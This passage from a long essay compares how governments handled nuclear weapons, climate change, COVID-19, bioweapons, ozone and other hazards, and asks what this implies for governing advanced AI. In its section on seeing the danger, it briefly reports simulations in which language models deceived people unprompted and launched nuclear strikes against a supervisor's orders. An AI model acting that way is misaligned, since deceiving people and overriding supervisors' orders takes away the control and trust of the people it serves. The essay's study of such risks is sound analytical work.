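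According to Hatz's summary, a 2021 study by the historian Waqar Zaidi and the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe found that support for the Baruch Plan, which owed much to the shock of the bomb, faded because of Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Cooperation came later and was less ambitious. Hatz also reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like. On this account, governments can cooperate on a terrible danger, but with nuclear weapons they took more than twenty years to do so.

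The treaty was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and the record on that is good. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Ten countries have ever built them, and nine have them today, because South Africa gave its weapons up. Kennedy was pressing for a ban on nuclear tests and said this would happen "unless we are successful", so in Schubert's terms he was giving a warning rather than a prediction. If he was exaggerating, comparing his figures with today's nine overstates the success. Even so, luck is a poor explanation for dozens of governments choosing, over decades, not to build a weapon that many of them could have built.

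The number of weapons is more ambiguous evidence of good management. In 1964 McNamara estimated that about 400 would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a society, but the American arsenal kept growing and peaked at over 31,000 in 1967. The world total passed 70,000 in the 1980s and had fallen by about four fifths, to roughly 13,400, by 2020. Governments deserve credit for the reduction, though they were largely removing an excess they had created. Mian and Pelopidas cite a simulation in which a war between the United States and Russia, fought with their 2020 forces, killed or injured more than 90 million people within a few hours.

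Arms control has since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year, according to *Russia Convinced Nuclear War Must Never Be Unleashed* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. That promise would be voluntary, and nobody would be able to inspect the weapons.

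Other limits are also under strain. In November 2025, after President Trump spoke of resuming nuclear tests, Putin told officials to assess whether Russia should prepare for its own, but said Russia would act only if another country broke the test ban first, TASS reported. At a spring 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Russian delegate said that American and Israeli attacks on Iran, including on nuclear sites under international inspection, had dealt the treaty system a severe blow (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). Russia is not a neutral judge, but the concern holds regardless of who raises it, because countries have less reason to accept inspections if inspected sites can still be attacked.

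### Evidence that could settle it

For Goldsboro, it would help to know how often crews handled the last type of switch without trouble, since thirty-odd accidental operations would be alarming in a thousand uses and much less so in a million. It would also help to know how many happened in crashes, because a switch that is reliable in normal flight may fail when an aircraft breaks up. For 1983, Soviet general staff records could show whether senior officers had already dismissed the alert or were waiting for Petrov's judgement. For B-59, the National Security Archive expects more details when Russia declassifies its documents on the submarines' mission. The most useful would be a record of the exact orders about the nuclear torpedoes and any statement by the officer in charge of the one on B-59.

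Newly opened archives could also help show whether management or luck explains most of the record. If management does, they should usually reveal further safeguards behind the ones that failed. If luck does, they should keep revealing incidents unknown to outsiders in which little remained to prevent disaster. The evidence so far is mixed, because the Goldsboro documents made that accident look worse and Podvig's work on Soviet procedures made 1983 look less dangerous.

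Bennett warns that any list of close calls is biased and incomplete because governments keep so much secret, so the known cases give only a lower bound on the true number. Much of the evidence comes from the United States, which has opened more of its files than most nuclear-armed countries. Scouras recommends re-examining old cases as new sources appear, as the Center for Naval Analyses did for the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union.

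Ellsberg believed that if B-59 had destroyed American ships, commanders who didn't know the submarine had a nuclear torpedo would have blamed a missile from Cuba. Kennedy had publicly promised to answer any such missile with a full retaliatory attack on the Soviet Union. He might have held back, but archives can't show whether he would have.

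## What the responses to climate change and pandemics show

People argue about why a nuclear disaster didn't happen, but climate change and COVID-19 have already done great harm, so with these people argue about why governments didn't do more to prevent it. Rivals, elections and agencies that worked badly might have kept even officials who fully believed the experts from doing more. Or perhaps governments thought the danger was too small to justify a bigger effort. Shlegeris's imagined opponent took the second view and expected people to do better once the stakes were really big.

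The reason matters a lot for a forecast. If the builder in the kitchen example was late only on small jobs, and put them off whenever a bigger one came in, a client who wants a whole new house has little reason to worry. But if the jobs ran late because the builder can't read a plan, the house will probably go worse than the kitchens did.

### Emissions since the Paris Agreement

In 2015 almost every government adopted the Paris Agreement, under which they aim to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' plans with what those goals require. In October 2026 it concluded that the world would pass 1.5°C after "decades of insufficient climate action", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

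The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about as much as in 2024, and UNEP can't yet tell whether emissions have peaked. Average growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, according to ZDFheute's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). But researchers attribute the fall partly to the Iran war, which cut oil use, and fires in peatlands and forests are pushing total carbon dioxide emissions up anyway.

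Warming projections give a better idea of what governments have achieved, because a policy adopted now mostly affects later emissions. Climate Action Tracker, a project of two research institutes, has followed the effect of governments' policies since 2009, and its *Historical Progress* gives its estimates from before and after the Paris Agreement. UNEP's estimate for 2015 comes from Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, and its latest ones come from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

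| What governments do | Warming by 2100, Climate Action Tracker | Warming by 2100, UNEP |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the policies they had in 2015 | 3.6°C | just below 4°C |
| Keep the policies they have in 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.8°C |
| Also meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their long-term net-zero targets | 2.1°C | 2.1°C |

Both organisations find that a decade of policy has taken roughly 1°C off the expected warming. Nearly all of Climate Action Tracker's improvement came before 2021, and progress has stalled since. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) attributes the stall to governments that slowed down and others, including the United States, Canada and New Zealand, that reversed their policies. Its estimate of 2.7°C has a wide range, from 2.2°C to 3.4°C.

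In UNEP's most ambitious remaining path, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and then fall. Emissions would have to drop 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, compared with 2025, but countries' current pledges would cut them by 5–8% and 11–15% by those dates. The path also depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, roughly eight years of emissions, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

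### Failure or partial success?

People who call this a failure judge it against the goal, which governments chose themselves and missed despite decades of notice. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, said "We procrastinated, and now we are saying this window has closed", according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*. Only six G20 countries are likely to meet their 2030 targets with current policies, and one of them is India, whose target allows its emissions to keep rising as long as its economy grows faster. The gap between pledges and policies seems to have narrowed, but mostly because the United States left the Paris Agreement and UNEP stopped counting the US pledge.

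People who call the agreement a partial success compare it with where the world was heading. Niklas Höhne, a climate researcher whose institute helps run the tracker, said in Climate Action Tracker's *little change in warming outlook now for four years* (2025) that the agreement "works", though not at the pace needed, and that it led to investment and reforms that wouldn't have happened otherwise. UNEP, drawing on more than 220 evaluations of climate policies, also found that policies for the electricity sector had cut emissions by an average of 9% compared with doing nothing, and that carbon taxes and trading schemes had cut them by 5–13%.

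The fall in the cost of clean energy is the optimists' best evidence. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) found in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* that since 2010 the cost of electricity has fallen by 89% from new solar plants and 71% from onshore wind, while the cost of large batteries has fallen by about 95%. More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced power more cheaply than any new fossil-fuel plant could. Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than UNEP's 2015 scenarios projected. The forecasters made the kind of mistake Schubert described by extending a trend and underestimating the response.

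But some of the apparent success comes from changes in the estimates. UNEP's projections fell by 0.3°C in 2025, and a third of that drop came from new methods. The outlook worsened in 2026, partly because researchers had revised past emissions upwards, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). Shifts of a tenth of a degree therefore mean little. The 1°C improvement since 2015 is too large to dismiss as a change in estimates, though the old projections may have overstated how much coal people would burn.

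#### Did governments think climate change mattered?

Whether governments responded to climate change in proportion to the danger depends on how much harm they expected. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, calculated in 2018 that the policy with the best balance of costs and benefits would let the world warm by about 3.5°C by 2100. Many economists think he greatly underestimated the damage. But a competent government that believed him could have produced this record, because it would consider today's policies more than adequate.

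Governments also had a reason to do too little even if they believed the higher estimates. For illustration, take a country that would suffer 2% of the world's climate damage. A measure that costs it $10 and spares the world $100 of damage is well worth it for humanity, but the country gets only $2 of the benefit, so a competent and selfish government would refuse. If climate change were four times as damaging, the country would get $8 and its government would still refuse. At six times the damage, it would get $12, and its government would act without a treaty.

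So Shlegeris's opponent could be right that people do better when the stakes are big enough, even if moderately higher stakes make no difference. The example also explains why solar power did so well, since a government will take the measure for its own benefit once it costs $1 instead of $10. Much of the recent growth in solar is therefore weak evidence that governments will pay for protection against a shared danger. The subsidies that Germany and other countries gave solar when it was expensive are better evidence, because those countries paid far more than they could expect to gain from a cooler climate.

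### COVID-19

A country could do a lot to protect itself from COVID-19 without waiting for other countries, so dependence on others is a much weaker excuse here than it is for climate change.

There were specific warnings before COVID-19. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. That year American officials also ran an exercise, Crimson Contagion, that simulated a flu virus spreading from China and killing 586,000 Americans. It showed that agencies didn't know who was in charge and that there wouldn't be enough protective equipment.

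Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus by 11 January 2020, and the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. The first American test kits were faulty, and regulators didn't let most other laboratories use their own tests until the end of February. Britain locked down on 23 March. Its public inquiry reported in 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave, roughly half of that wave's deaths there.

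Others did use the time. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day China reported the outbreak, and recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 in the whole of 2020. Being an island helped Taiwan but doesn't fully explain its low death count, since Britain is an island too. South Korea approved its first commercial test on 4 February. Worldwide, the WHO estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic, nearly three times the official count of COVID-19 deaths.

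Low estimates of the danger don't fully explain the delay. On 7 February President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward, on tape, that the virus was deadlier than a bad flu, and later said he had wanted to play it down. British officials were working with a worst case of around half a million deaths weeks before the lockdown. But Britain's pandemic plan, written for influenza in 2011, assumed that nobody could stop such a virus from spreading and that trying would waste resources. The officials who followed it had accepted that the stakes were high but had ruled out the most useful response in advance. This is a third possibility, in which a government can act but believes it can't.

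#### The vaccines

The same governments did far better with vaccines. American volunteers received the first trial doses on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after the virus's genome was published, and Britain approved a vaccine on 2 December. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop. Years of research on related coronaviruses had shown scientists which part of the virus to target. The American government also committed more than $10 billion, much of it to buy doses and build factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in its first year.

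Kokotajlo acknowledged that a government might be competent at a hard task and incompetent at an easier one, and this is a clear example, since stocking masks is much easier than inventing a vaccine. Developing vaccines also demanded less of politicians than early restrictions would have. Rich countries had the necessary money and scientists, and most people didn't have to do anything for the trials, whereas early restrictions would have burdened everyone before most voters had seen any harm. Sharing vaccines was also much harder than inventing them. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

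### After the pandemic

Krakovna had hoped that institutions might learn from a disaster, and the years after 2020 are a good test of that.

In 2021 the Biden administration proposed about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness as part of a large spending bill. Supporters inside the government got the money onto the agenda but couldn't protect it from competing priorities, and it was dropped as the bill shrank. The following year the administration asked Congress for $88 billion over five years, which Congress also didn't approve. In December 2022 Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a White House office for pandemic policy and improved some powers and planning, but provided far less money than the administration had requested. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that had worked so well against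 COVID-19.

WHO members adopted a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025, but it isn't yet in force. They left one part for later, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish this annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), and 60 of them must ratify it before it takes effect.

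The dispute is over what countries get in return for sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous new pathogens. Drug companies need this material, which often comes from poorer countries, and those countries want a guaranteed share of the resulting vaccines and medicines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending the WHO samples of bird flu because it expected to be unable to afford the vaccines companies would make from them. Richer countries now want companies to be able to download sequences anonymously, and Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains that nobody could then make those companies share the benefits. African countries have proposed keeping samples and data in the country or region they came from and requiring companies to sign a contract with the WHO before they get access (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat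 Returns to Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives the new target as May 2027. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 some delegations agreed there was no reason to rush, "given the stakes involved". WHO's director-general had argued the opposite in July, saying that the next pandemic wouldn't wait. High stakes can evidently slow people down as well as speed them up, because each side has more to lose by giving way.

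The WHO's membership has also shrunk. The United States, long its largest funder, stopped taking part in the negotiations in January 2025 and left the organisation a year later. Argentina announced in 2025 that it would also leave.

All this looks like a country that can still negotiate and legislate but has turned to other priorities. The annex is different because negotiators have kept meeting for more than a year and still disagree. If they fail, that will be evidence that governments are unable to reach a deal, at least when it requires rich and poor countries to trade things both consider vital.

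### Virus research: a test of Soares's claim

In October 2022, Soares complained that efforts to reform dangerous virus research had made no progress. Someone asked in reply whether he would change his estimate if governments restricted the research within a year. Governments did not do so in that time, but the American government did within three years.

The United States had already restricted gain-of-function research before COVID-19. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it paused funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. In December 2017, two years before COVID-19, it relaxed the rules by lifting the pause and reviewing proposals case by case.

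In May 2024 the Biden administration published a stricter review system, due to start a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order that went further. The order:

- ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight;
- told agencies to suspend such research at home until there was a new policy, which the White House was to write within 120 days;
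- threatened institutions that broke the rules with up to five years without federal life-science grants.

The National Institutes of Health then suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, and many scientists complained that these posed no pandemic risk. The 120 days ended in September 2025, and the lasting ban on federal funding came in 2026.

No other major country has adopted anything similar, and the American order mainly covers federally funded research. But six years from outbreak to ban is fairly ordinary for a large reform, which campaigners often expect to take six to ten years, so the delay suggests that the government was slow more than that it was unable to act.

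How this happened is less reassuring than the result. Soares had asked why anyone should expect reasonable advisers to have more influence in future, and there is little sign that they did. The order came from a new president whose party had embraced the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. The same administration left the WHO and cancelled the mRNA projects, so it reduced one pandemic risk while weakening protection against others. A government weighing the stakes of a pandemic would be unlikely to do all of this. A shift in party politics explains it better, and the next shift may not favour safety.

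### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositary governments, along with the United States and Britain. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that secretly worked on weapons such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

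The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible. Meselson then led a team that mapped where the victims had been on one day and found that most of them were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

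Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. American, British and Russian officials agreed to visit each other's sites in 1992, but the visits ended within a few years.

There is a strong case that governments could not have verified the Biological Weapons Convention at first. Soviet leaders refused to allow foreign inspectors in 1972, and a plant that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. But Western governments didn't try very hard either, partly because many of their experts thought germs made poor weapons and a cheat would gain little. They misjudged how much the Soviet military valued such weapons. By 2001 the Soviet Biopreparat programme was widely known, and negotiators had a draft system of inspections almost ready. The United States rejected it, arguing that inspectors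 wouldn't catch determined cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets, and the convention still has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union had plenty of ability, and its leaders put enormous resources into the programme because they thought the military stakes were high. As with Szilard's warning about the atomic bomb, a high estimate of a weapon's power led to more work on building it.

### Does effort grow with the stakes?

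Effort grew in these cases, but mostly in response to harm that people could already see. Experts had pointed out by 2019 that the expected cost of a pandemic was high. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board estimated in 2020 that proper preparation would cost about $5 per person, or around $40 billion worldwide, each year. By the autumn of 2021, governments had committed about $17 trillion in spending, tax relief and loans to deal with COVID-19, according to the International Monetary Fund, which would have paid for more than 400 years of preparation.

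Nuclear history fits this pattern, because leaders were more careful during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 than in the years of planning before it. Shlegeris's opponent could cite this as support, since people did respond to enormous stakes once they felt them. Shlegeris could reply that they responded late, and that they responded at all only because the early harm was survivable or the danger was visible in time.

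The best cases for telling whether governments fail because they can't respond well or because they underestimate the danger would be those where officials believed the danger was great, their country could protect itself without help, and the harm hadn't arrived. No country can protect itself from climate change alone, and the same was true of the Soviet programme for every country except the Soviet Union. February 2020 comes closest to meeting all three conditions, and most governments did badly. Those that did well had mostly faced a similar outbreak before, as Taiwan did with SARS in 2003 and South Korea did with MERS in 2015. Experience wasn't always enough, though. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, but in 2019 Canadian officials threw out two million expired masks from the national stockpile without replacing them.

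Knowing what officials believed at the time would settle the question, but that is the hardest thing to establish. Britain's COVID-19 inquiry took sworn evidence from ministers and advisers and obtained their private messages. The United States, where more than a million people died of the disease, has never set up an independent national commission to do the same. The best evidence of what its president thought in February 2020 is still a journalist's recording of a conversation with him.

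## Hazards that were contained, and how AI compares with them

Governments and scientists have handled some global hazards much better than climate change or COVID-19. How much optimism those successes justify about AI depends on what caused them and whether the same causes apply to AI.

### Successes, fast and slow

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in fridges and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Governments later tightened the treaty, and every member of the UN has ratified it. The world has now phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers.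 UN scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The WHO began an intensive campaign against it in 1967, when it was still killing about two million people a year. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million. The Soviet Union had proposed the campaign and donated much of the vaccine, and American experts helped run it, even though the two countries were enemies and the Soviet military was working on smallpox as a weapon.

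In 1998 NASA aimed to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global disaster. It met that goal about three years late. In 2005 Congress asked it to find 90% of those over 140 metres by 2020, but by then astronomers had found fewer than half. In a 2022 test, NASA deflected a small asteroid called Dimorphos by crashing a spacecraft into it.

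The year-2000 problem (Y2K) came from programs that stored years as two digits, so that 2000 looked the same as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and only minor faults occurred at the new year. Some countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, so nobody knows how much of the work was necessary.

Leaded petrol took far longer to contain. American companies began selling it in 1923, and within two years several workers who made the lead additive had died of poisoning. For decades the industry paid for most of the research into its product's safety. The United States began phasing it out in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

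The effort to contain the risks of genetic engineering was a partial success. In 1974 biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on safety rules. American officials issued formal guidelines in 1976 and soon relaxed them because the danger seemed smaller than feared. Scientists showed that they could pause research, but only for months and before there was much money in the field.

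In the quicker successes, acting was cheap and mostly in the interest of whoever had to act. CFCs brought in only about 2% of revenue at DuPont, the biggest producer, and DuPont could also sell the replacements. American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would leave the United States better off even if no other country cut them, because it would prevent so many skin cancers. Smallpox had a cheap vaccine, symptoms that anyone could recognise and no animal hosts. Nobody makes money from asteroid impacts. With Y2K, each company could repair its own computers without waiting for its rivals, and everyone knew the deadline.

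Leaded petrol was profitable, and most of its harm was invisible, which may explain why it lasted nearly a century. But these cases are famous because of how they turned out, so they can suggest which features make a hazard easier to contain, but not how often hazards with those features are contained.

### Technologies that people left alone

AI promises far more money than CFCs ever did, so it would help to know whether people have ever given up something really valuable. The research group AI Impacts has looked for examples. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a temptation counts as resisted if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has three cases that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated:

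- **Geoengineering.** Reflecting some sunlight back into space could reduce global warming. AI Impacts puts the benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century and the cost at $1–10 billion a year. Climate scientists and campaigners have stopped even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** Many countries have banned it or made it very expensive. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight has raised the cost of building an American plant tenfold.
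- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* credits social norms, especially when regulators enforce them. For example, an oil executive who paid to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would be seen as a villain. Regulators also have a strong reason to refuse approval, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something useful. Scientists have the most influence while a field is young. Researchers avoided writing about geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers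 had grown more than twentyfold.

These cases show that people can refuse a valuable technology, but they don't show that people choose well which technologies to refuse. AI Impacts itself calls public support for the present nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken", and more people die when a vaccine is delayed, so people may have been too cautious in at least two of the three cases.

It is also unclear how tempted anyone was. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no company can sell, and Pfizer might not have earned much more by finishing its vaccine a month earlier. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own examples. It expects companies to find it easier to keep the value that AI creates. A few prominent scientists could also no longer make AI research taboo, because many people have already built careers on it.

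AI Impacts also lists the genetic engineering of humans as a plausible case that it hasn't investigated. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a 2021 online chat, an anonymous participant suggested that public opposition had slowed that research, so public fear might slow AI too. Yudkowsky answered that the opposition had ruled out good uses along with bad ones and driven the science into other countries. He thought officials might treat fear of AI as a reason to build it first. Officials responded that way to Szilard's warning about the atomic bomb, but nothing similar seems to have happened with geoengineering, where nobody feared coming second.

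### Eight features

Schubert, who named sleepwalk bias, also asked when people really are likely to sleepwalk into disaster. In a 2016 addition to *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, he gave five conditions that make it more likely:

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
2. It is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen, or the people who could act can't easily observe it coming. He gives the 2008 financial crisis and possibly AGI as examples.
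3. People can see the danger, but it isn't vivid enough to outweigh more immediate concerns, especially for voters. His example is climate change.
4. The people who need to cooperate are in conflict, as in 1914, or each of them waits for someone else to pay, as with climate change.
5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Speed, uncertainty and more immediate concerns keep people from noticing a danger in time, and conflict and technical difficulty keep them from dealing with it once they have noticed. The quicker successes mostly avoided these five obstacles, and Y2K, whose deadline was known years ahead, avoided them almost completely.

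The table combines Schubert's conditions with what seems to have helped in the successes. Ozone is there for comparison.

| Feature | Ozone loss | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | Pandemics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes, from 1985 | Yes, from 1945 | Yes, but gradual | Yes, once a disease spreads | Small so far; the worst behaviour is mostly in tests |
| Agreed danger | Mostly | Yes | Mostly, after decades | In general, but not early in an outbreak | No |
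| Cheap substitute | Yes | No | Yes for much electricity, less so elsewhere | Vaccines, but only after a delay | Disputed |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes, nine countries | No | No | Few at the frontier, and few chip suppliers |
| Profit from continuing | Small | Small, but large military value | Very large | Small, though precautions are costly | Very large |
| Need for rivals to agree | Limited | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
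| Time available | Decades | Decades to reduce the danger, minutes in a crisis | Decades | Weeks | Perhaps only a few years |
| Chance to learn from a first failure | Yes | After an accident, yes; after a full-scale war, perhaps not | Partly, since some damage is permanent | Yes, at great cost | Disputed |

Adding up the favourable entries wouldn't give a probability, because nobody knows how much each feature matters. Nuclear weapons have unfavourable entries in several rows, yet no country has used one in war since 1945.

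### Seeing the danger

The harm from AI is less visible than ozone depletion was, and there is less agreement about the danger. Some of the most alarming AI behaviour has come from tests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which language models played military or political leaders. In one study of twelve models, some deceived people without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Sceptics can reply that the models were playing a game, whereas measurements of the ozone over Antarctica were much harder to dismiss.

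According to Hatz, disagreement about the risks is also a standard objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. But governments can act without complete agreement. They signed the Montreal Protocol two weeks before an Antarctic expedition released its evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing the ozone hole. They could act on incomplete evidence partly because the first cuts cost so little, and doing so would be harder with AI.

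Yudkowsky thinks agreeing about AI will be particularly hard because AI gets more rewarding as it gets more dangerous. In an early 2023 interview with the podcast *Bankless*, published as *Full Transcript*, he compared AI to nuclear weapons that people could make from a billion tons of laundry detergent. These weapons would "spit out gold" until they got large enough to ignite the atmosphere, and nobody could calculate how large that was.

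The image comes from the Manhattan Project. Physicists worried that an atomic bomb might set off a reaction in the air's nitrogen, did the calculations, and found good reasons to believe it wouldn't. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers have no equivalent calculation. He said that if every scientist could calculate the same threshold, humanity might have a chance of agreeing to stay below it, even though smaller amounts of detergent would still produce gold.

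The comparison assumes a fatal threshold, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. But its point about incentives holds even if the worst outcome is much milder than extinction. A company has a reason to build the next model if each one earns more and no one can show which will be dangerous. A government might want more nuclear weapons, but they didn't earn money, and everyone knew what they would do if used.

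### Money, secrecy and chips

Governments built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are developing AI and competing for the lead. Fujimoto and Benz note that companies may give less weight than governments to the national interest. DuPont could give up CFCs without much financial loss, but AI is the main business of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and Amodei expects it to be worth trillions of dollars a year.

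A cheap substitute would make restraint easier. One proposal is *tool AI*, which would do much of the useful work without combining broad ability, great skill and the freedom to act alone. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, discussed it in a 2026 essay on *capability restraint*, meaning deliberate limits on how fast AI becomes more powerful. He thinks such tools could provide many of the benefits, but suspects that giving up AI that combines all three traits would sacrifice more than supporters hope. A fridge still keeps food cold with a different gas in it, but a tool that needs a person to direct each step isn't an equal replacement for an agent that can do a whole job, and customers will pay a lot for the agent.

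AI is also harder to inspect than missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. There is no comparable measurement for an AI model, because researchers can't yet read a model's inner workings well enough to convince other experts that it is safe. AI training may also be hard to locate. AI Impacts points out that anyone can see a nuclear power plant being built, while a data centre training a powerful AI may look just like one updating a search engine.

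Chips are the main reason to think AI could be controlled. Carlsmith thinks governments have real leverage because developers need huge numbers of specialised chips to train and run the most advanced models, and these chips come from a very specific supply chain. Many of the scholars in Hatz's review treat chips as the equivalent of uranium. One proposal, "Chips for Peace", would have countries regulate their own AI companies, share the benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips to countries that don't take part. Critics say such a club could deepen the divide between rich and poor countries, and they make the same criticism of the nuclear treaties.

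Yudkowsky now favours a similar approach. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), he proposed collecting the specialised chips in a limited number of data centres and allowing their use only under international supervision. This proposal depends on the chips being scarce, whereas his detergent comparison suggested that the ingredients for AI were too common to control.

The leverage from controlling chips may shrink with time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two thirds each year. At that rate, if a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take about 120 in four years. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb, by contrast, hasn't fallen a hundredfold since 1945. Controlling chips could delay dangerous models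 by a few years, but a permanent limit would also have to cover research into better training methods, which is much harder to monitor.

### Whether rivals could agree

Countries that want to slow AI down face the problem that rivals may carry on. People often describe this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Carlsmith argues that AI may be easier than that, and uses an invented example with two countries:

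- If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance that humanity goes extinct.
- If your rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, and your rival shapes the world if people survive.
- If both go slowly, the chance is 10%, and neither side dominates.

A country whose rival is racing does better to race too, because racing lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and gives it more influence afterwards. But if the rival is going slowly, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and the influence gained if the world survives is unlikely to be worth that. So each country does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag if they all cooperate but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave.

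AI may be easier to handle than climate change in this respect. A country that burns coal while others cut their emissions benefits from their cuts and keeps its cheap power, so it has a reason to keep burning coal whatever they do. In Carlsmith's example, neither country has a reason to break an agreement as long as it believes the other will keep it. He adds that a country that assumes its rival will cheat can bring about the race it fears.

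The weakness is that both countries have to believe the numbers. A leader who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% no matter who builds superintelligence has little reason to wait, and may not even want an agreement. Carlsmith says this could make the real situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma. Disagreement about the danger therefore does more harm with AI than it did with CFCs, because the United States had reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries believed.

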